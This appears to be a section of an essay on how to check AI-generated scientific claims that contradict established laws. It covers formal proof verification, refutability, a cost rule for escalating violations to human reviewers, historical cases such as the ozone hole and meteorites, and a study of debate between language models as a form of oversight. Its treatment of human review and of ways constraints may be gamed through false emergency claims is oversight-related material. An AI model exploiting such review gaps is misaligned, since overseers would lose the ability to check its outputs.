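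### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

People can check a formal proof without reading most of it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a strict language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. For the gluon formula, the physicists published an ordinary written argument that other physicists can follow, not one written for a proof assistant, although OpenAI's announcement calls it "a formal proof".

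The largest example so far confirmed a result that mathematicians expected. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step. An invalid step could have passed only if all the checkers shared a fault. No group of humans could have given comparable assurance by reading the proof.

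The program can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people have in mind. An author might define a term slightly differently, or add an assumption that makes the statement easy to prove. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* reports that the group behind Lean's main library did this for the Riemann hypothesis and found that the formal theorem matched the standard one.

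In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But even if the Lean proof is correct, it does not verify the argument in the paper.

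This is a bigger obstacle for scientific laws. Cornelio and colleagues note that translating an informal problem into a formal one can introduce errors unless a person verifies the translation. A computer could confirm that a claim about a chemical reaction follows from stated assumptions, but somebody would still have to test those assumptions in a laboratory.

### Claims that nobody can refute

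None of these tests can begin until it is clear what result would count against the claim. This is clear for the gluon formula, which applies to a specified region and gives a definite value for every number of gluons. One disagreement with the recursion for seven gluons would have refuted it.

Mossel argues that the more ambitious claims about AI discovery don't meet this standard. He takes Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be refutable and applies it to the claim that a language model reasoned its way to something new. The model may instead have reproduced something from its training data, perhaps in different words. To tell which happened, outsiders would have to search that data, which no major commercial developer publishes. They would also need the same version of the model, which the developer may since have updated, and the log of prompts that Mossel wants published.

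Prompts can matter a great deal in judging a model's contribution. In early 2026, OpenAI attempted ten unpublished research problems that mathematicians had set as a test, and claimed six correct solutions. According to Anthropic's account, one prompt suggested a particular technique and warned where the difficulty would lie. Such a hint doesn't invalidate a solution, but it makes the solution weaker evidence that a model can find one by itself. For the graviton paper, OpenAI published the transcript of the first exchange, so outsiders can judge at least that part of the model's contribution.

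Mossel also wants to know what the same researchers would have achieved without the model. Strominger, who worked on the gluon formula, told the Harvard Gazette that his team might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found the answer.

These objections concern credit and capability, so they don't cast doubt on the formula, which anyone can test. Whether the model reasoned or remembered doesn't affect whether the law has an exception, but it matters for deciding how far to trust the model's next claim that breaks a law. If the model retrieved a forgotten paper, its success is weak evidence of how it would do on a question that nobody has answered.

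The refutability problem becomes more serious when a developer withholds the result. OpenAI also announced in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the physics of gluons, rests on sound foundations. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and a committee of five physicists is withholding it until its members are convinced it is correct. Their caution may be sensible, but outsiders can't find mistakes in a proof they can't read. Until the committee releases it, the announcement gives nobody else a reason to change a constraint.

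## When and how to send a violation to human reviewers

Testing a surprising answer always takes somebody's time, and a model that answers a million questions can break its constraints thousands of times. Fluri and colleagues note that testers could loosen their strict rules to catch more possible errors, then have a person vet those errors. Most domain laws have exceptions, so supervisors who use these laws always need such vetting and have to decide which violations deserve it.

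### The escalation rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the violating answer is right, estimated with the formula for the odds. Let $V$ be the value of finding out that it is right, and $C$ the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile when

$$pV > C.$$

$V$ includes what people gain from using the answer and the harm they avoid by no longer relying on a wrong law. It also includes the benefit in every other case that the constraint would have misjudged, so $V$ is larger when the constraint is heavily used. $C$ includes the reviewers' time and any tests they order.

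Reviewing in stages can be worthwhile when fully reviewing every violation isn't. Suppose $p$ is 2%, $V$ is \$10,000 and a full review costs \$400. The expected value is only \$200, so a full review fails the rule. Now suppose that rerunning the model costs \$5, exposes 70% of the wrong answers and never discredits a right one. About 31% of violations survive the rerun, and 6.4% of the survivors are right, so a full review of a survivor is worth about \$640. The average cost per violation, including the rerun, is about \$131, which is less than the \$200 expected value.

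The rule is unreliable when $p$ is tiny and $V$ is enormous. A machine that made free energy might be worth trillions of dollars, so even a one-in-a-billion chance would seem to justify an expensive review. But nobody can estimate $p$ that precisely, and anyone who wants attention can exaggerate $V$. Supervisors can cap $V$, or refuse to review such claims until somebody proposes a cheap test that would settle them.

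### One week's queue

Suppose a chemical company's reviewers have 90 hours a week, and an hour of their time costs \$100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Violation | Number waiting | Chance of being right | Value if right | Hours per review | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing check, for a product about to enter production | 3 | 10% | \$60,000 | 6 | \$1,000 |
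| Rule of thumb about yields | 10 | 40% | \$3,000 | 2 | \$600 |
| Weighing check, in routine screening | 1,000 | 2% | \$2,000 | 1 | \$40 |
| Conservation of energy | 1 | 1 in a billion | \$10 billion | 40 | \$0.25 |

Only the first two kinds are worth more than \$100 an hour, and reviewing all of them takes 38 hours. The best use of most of the remaining time is to review 50 of the 1,000 routine rejects, chosen at random, even though each is worth only \$40 on average. This is because the 2% is an estimate, and the supervisors can't find out that it is wrong if nobody looks at the rejects.

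If 2% of the rejects are sound, 50 reviews find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

If 2% of routine rejects are sound, three weekly samples of 50 have a 95% chance of including at least one sound answer. Finding one in a single sample suggests that a company with 1,000 routine rejects a week is discarding about 20 sound answers. If the sample contains none, the true share could still be as high as 6%. Reviewing every routine reject would become worthwhile at 5%, and at that rate a sample of 50 would still contain no sound answers about 8% of the time.

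A program should draw the sample, because people tend to pick interesting cases. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases came from the sample, or they may take them less seriously.

A sudden rise in violations deserves a review even if no single violation does. If a check normally fails about 20 times a week and then fails 60 times, the increase is very unlikely to be chance. Something has changed in the model, the data or the world, and one review may explain all 60 failures.

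The CMS experiment at CERN, which records particle collisions, works under much tighter limits. Bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. Fast electronics have about four microseconds to assess each crossing, and they select roughly 100,000 per second. Computers then examine those and store a few thousand per second, and the rest are permanently lost. Most of the selection rules describe collisions that physicists already want to study. Since 2024, CMS has also used a small neural network that learned what ordinary collisions look like and selects those that differ most from them. The physicists set its threshold to limit its share of the capacity. They also keep some crossings at random to measure what the other rules miss.

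An unusual collision may come from a detector fault or a rare but known process, so the network only selects collisions for people to examine. It can also miss a new particle whose collisions look ordinary in the few quantities it receives. A queue that selects only striking violations can likewise miss important ones that look ordinary, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

### The ozone hole

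According to a popular story, NASA's software threw away the satellite readings that would have revealed the Antarctic ozone hole, and NASA found them only after British scientists announced the hole in 1985. People who worked on the data dispute much of this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | A NASA satellite measures very low ozone over Antarctica |
| Mid-1984 | NASA's team processes those data and notices a jump in flagged readings |
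| October 1984 | New readings from the South Pole station confirm the satellite's |
| December 1984 | The team submits a summary for a conference in Prague |
| May 1985 | The British Antarctic Survey publishes its discovery |
| August 1985 | The team shows its map of the hole in Prague |

Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, wrote in a letter printed in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) that the software flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. He called this a reasonable check because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad. The software kept the flagged readings, and the team noticed the sudden increase in flags. McPeters traced the popular story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a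 television interview.

According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the software that converted the satellite's light measurements into ozone amounts relied on 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which contained between 200 and 650 units of ozone. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it rejected many of the Antarctic ones, keeping them but leaving them out of the normal results. The team later got usable values by extending the profiles to lower ozone amounts.

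The team next compared the satellite's readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported a normal 300 units because its observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The two measurements disagreed, and the wrong one matched expectations, so the team hesitated for months.

Joseph Farman, who led the British work, gave an account less favorable to NASA. In an interview that a reader quotes on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, he said that NASA's software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was told. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, and the conference summary supports that. Bhartia and McPeters claim that the team found the problem within hours of processing the data, but the only evidence for this is the word of people who were involved.

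On either account, people can still be criticized for how they passed on information. In October 1983 Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites confirmed values of about 200 units at Britain's Halley Bay station. His letter went to a group that worked with balloons, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there contacted the satellite team. That team was about nine months behind in its processing, so it couldn't have answered at once. But it could have learned of a second ground station, whose data weren't in the international archive.

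There had also been an earlier chance. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting in 1978 where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Most of the failures were over Antarctica, and one kind of failure was an implausibly low ozone value. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour at the team's weekly meeting but did not resolve the matter. The plot may not have shown the later hole, but nobody seems to have been responsible for following it up.

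### What reviewers receive, and who they are

Shanklin's letter contained a good question but reached people without the data to answer it. A case file should therefore let reviewers start work without hunting for information:

- the question, the model's answer and the model's version
- the constraint's written record, including its premises, scope and tolerance, and the size of the violation
- where every number in the check came from
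- how the case reached the queue, for example through a random sample, and how many times someone ran the model
- the estimate of $p$ and the results of any quick tests
- what depends on the answer, and by when
- the model's argument for the answer, in a separate part

The argument is separate so that reviewers can write down what evidence would convince them before they read it. If they read a fluent argument first, they may lower their standard without noticing.

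A programmer and someone who knows the data should look first, because faults in the program or the data are the most likely reason for a correct answer to fail the check. If they find none, the case goes to an expert on the law, an expert on the measurements, and someone from another field who has no stake in the law. The model's developers can answer questions but shouldn't vote. The reviewers then choose one of three outcomes.

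| Outcome | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Output rejected | Reviewers find the model's error, or the answer fails a test that a right answer would pass | They record the reason, and the case stays on file |
| Constraint revised | Evidence from outside the model shows a fault in the data, the program or the law | The people entitled to change the constraint correct it, even if they only add one exception |
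| Question left open | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | Someone takes responsibility for the case, with a date and a list of evidence that would reopen it sooner |

Reviewers who can't decide on an answer may be tempted to reject it, because a rejection ends the review. The ozone team would have made that mistake if it had fully trusted the South Pole readings.

### Perpetual motion and stones from the sky

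In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or claimed solutions to three old geometry problems, such as squaring the circle. The Academy said that perpetual motion was impossible and that its pursuit had ruined families. It was right to reject all of these claims, although nobody could yet prove it. Physicists established conservation of energy in the 1840s, and mathematicians proved the last of the three problems impossible in 1882. The Academy had seen many such claims and no successes, so its estimate of $p$ was sound and further reviews would have wasted time.

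The same Academy was wrong about meteorites. After villagers at Lucé reported in 1768 that a stone had fallen from the sky, a committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier analysed it and concluded that it was an ordinary stone, rich in iron sulphide, which lightning had probably struck. When hundreds of people signed a statement about another fall, at Barbotan in 1790, scientists ridiculed it. In 1803 some 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and Jean-Baptiste Biot went there to investigate. He found similar stones scattered over a long oval area, no local rock like them, and matching accounts from witnesses who didn't know one another. His report convinced most scientists.

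A review can still reach the wrong answer. The Academy examined a meteorite and wrongly concluded that it hadn't fallen from the sky. It was right to refuse to look at perpetual-motion machines, which had failed many times when people tried them. A blanket refusal to consider reports of falling stones would have been much harder to justify, because the belief that stones don't fall from the sky had little support from systematic observation and rested mostly on the lack of any known way for them to get up there.

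The United States patent office refuses perpetual motion claims less firmly than the Academy did. Under its manual for examiners, only cases involving perpetual motion ordinarily require a working model to show that the invention works. Other applicants whose inventions an examiner doubts can choose their own kind of proof. The rule allows a true exception to be recognised, and makes the claimant pay for most of the evidence.

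In 1980, Joseph Newman applied to patent a machine that he said gave out more energy than it took in. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the patent office's appeal board held that an examiner only has to point out that an invention contradicts known scientific principles. The inventor then has to show either that it doesn't contradict them or that the principles are wrong. Newman refused for years to supply a model of his machine, until a court ordered him to.

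When a model claims an exception to one of the strongest laws, a supervisor can require a prediction that a cheap experiment could refute before sending the claim to human reviewers. This rule keeps out most errors, but it also keeps out true exceptions that are expensive to test, so it suits only laws as well supported as conservation of energy.

### Acting before the question is settled

Reviews can take years, and people usually have to act before a review ends. If they can find a plan that is safe whether or not the law holds, they don't need to decide what to believe before acting.

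Suppose a model predicts that a planned reaction will release gas, although an accepted rule implies that it won't. The reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the model is right. If it is, a sealed vessel will burst and cause \$5 million of damage.

| Plan | Cost if the law holds | Cost if the model is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed vessel | \$0 | \$5,000,000 | \$50,000 |
| Vessel with a vent | \$2,000 | \$2,000 | \$2,000 |
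| Cancel the reaction | \$100,000 | \$100,000 | \$100,000 |

Fitting a vent is the best plan unless the model's chance of being right is below 0.04%, so the engineers can fit it even if they believe the model is almost certainly wrong.

A model may instead claim that something is safer than the law implies. If it reports that patients can tolerate ten times the accepted maximum dose of a drug, doctors can keep using the accepted dose while others run a careful trial.

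In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women. The death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors rejected his explanation because it contradicted their theories of disease. They could have kept those theories and still washed their hands as a precaution, since washing would have done little harm if he was wrong.

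Sometimes no such plan exists, and obeying a wrong law is dangerous. For decades doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded that evidence available since 1970 had pointed to a higher risk of sudden death for babies sleeping on their fronts. Acting on that evidence, they found, might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in Britain alone. Parents couldn't wait for certainty, because a baby has to sleep in some position.

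In such cases, the decision depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let $H_L$ be the harm from obeying the law if it is false, and $H_M$ the harm from following the model if it is wrong. Following the model does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{H_M}{H_M + H_L}.$$

If obeying a false law would be nine times as harmful as following a wrong model, the threshold for following the model is a 10% chance that it is correct, so it can be right to act on its answer even when that answer is probably wrong.

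This exception is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to get round a constraint can claim that delay is dangerous. A named person outside the project, rather than the model or its developers, should therefore decide whether a case is an emergency. That person should start with the smallest reversible step and measure what happens. The case also goes to the front of the queue, because $V$ includes the harm that a quick answer would prevent.

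### Reviewers who share the disputed theory

Lavoisier's committee included some of the best scientists in France, but they started from the same assumption as everyone else. This is the weak point of human review, because the experts who would naturally judge a law mostly became experts by learning it.

Patent examiners work under a similar standard. USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013) tells them to assess whether someone with ordinary skill in the field would find a claimed use credible, considering evidence such as test data and expert statements. Seymore's *Patently Impossible* (2011) notes that applications challenging well-established principles already raise red flags at the office. This is a sensible defence against claims of perpetual motion, but an application based on a true exception to a law would raise the same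 red flags.

If $d$ is the chance that reviewers recognise a right answer as right, the value of a review falls from $pV$ to $pdV$. With $d = 0.2$, the chance that the random sample of 50 rejects turns up at least one recognised right answer falls from 64% to 18%. In most weeks, the reviewers would tell the supervisors that every reject deserved rejection. The supervisors would then grow more confident in the constraint because their reviewers believed in it too.

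Reviewers can also accept a violation that is wrong. Newman called three witnesses, including a physicist with a doctorate. According to the court, all three had started as sceptics, and two had invested with him. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the violations that are right and 10% of those that are wrong. If 2% of the violations they see are right, only 14% of the ones they accept will be right. Expert approval on its own is therefore a poor reason to revise a constraint.

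Supervisors can estimate both error rates by mixing in cases whose answers they already know, including true exceptions to familiar rules. But some expert has usually already understood these exceptions, so reviewers will probably do worse on one that nobody has thought of.

A superhuman argument can also be too long or too unfamiliar for any reviewer to follow. Reviewers then shouldn't accept or reject the answer based on the argument. They should leave the question open and look for a way to settle it without having to understand the argument.

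### Ways around the reviewers' limits

When reviewers already accept the law in dispute, the best remedy is an experiment, if one is possible. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes how the National Bureau of Standards compared the power going into Newman's machine with the power coming out. Nobody asked the testers to examine his theory. They plainly accepted conservation of energy, and the Bureau's director wrote in the foreword that he could think of no way for any device to break it. But if the machine had worked, they would still have measured more power coming out than going in.

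The testers published their plan beforehand and took at least two nearly independent measurements of both input and output. In 77 recorded measurements, the machine returned between 27% and 77% of the energy supplied. A filter in their equipment lowered the measured input by about 3%, which made the machine look slightly better than it was.

Newman's lawyer objected that the filters and an electrical connection to the ground had excluded sharp spikes of current, which might have been recharging the machine's batteries. The court rejected the objection, partly because Newman had declined to say where the output should be measured and hadn't objected to the plan. *Inoperability*, a chapter on patent law, reports that the appeals court upheld the ruling. Reviewers can test a model's claim without trusting its theory, but they should first settle what to measure and choose the instruments themselves,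 because a model that misunderstands the law may also misunderstand what its own experiment measures.

With a formal proof, reviewers don't have to follow a long argument, but they still have to test the premises, so a proof could not have settled the dispute over meteorites.

In adversarial review, a person or another model is assigned to find the flaw in an answer, and the reviewers judge only the step on which the two sides disagree. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in which two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but the models could support their claims with verified quotations from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

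That is encouraging, but the judges lacked information rather than ability, and a quotation from a story is easy to understand. In a dispute about a law, reviewers may be unable to follow the decisive step and may then side with the more persuasive model. The two models may also share a mistake, so the critic's failure to find a flaw is only modest evidence that there is none. Adversarial review is most useful for exposing a bad answer or finding the step that an experiment should test. When it does neither and no experiment is practical, the case stays open, and the people who depend on the answer have to keep paying for plans that are safe whether or not the law holds.
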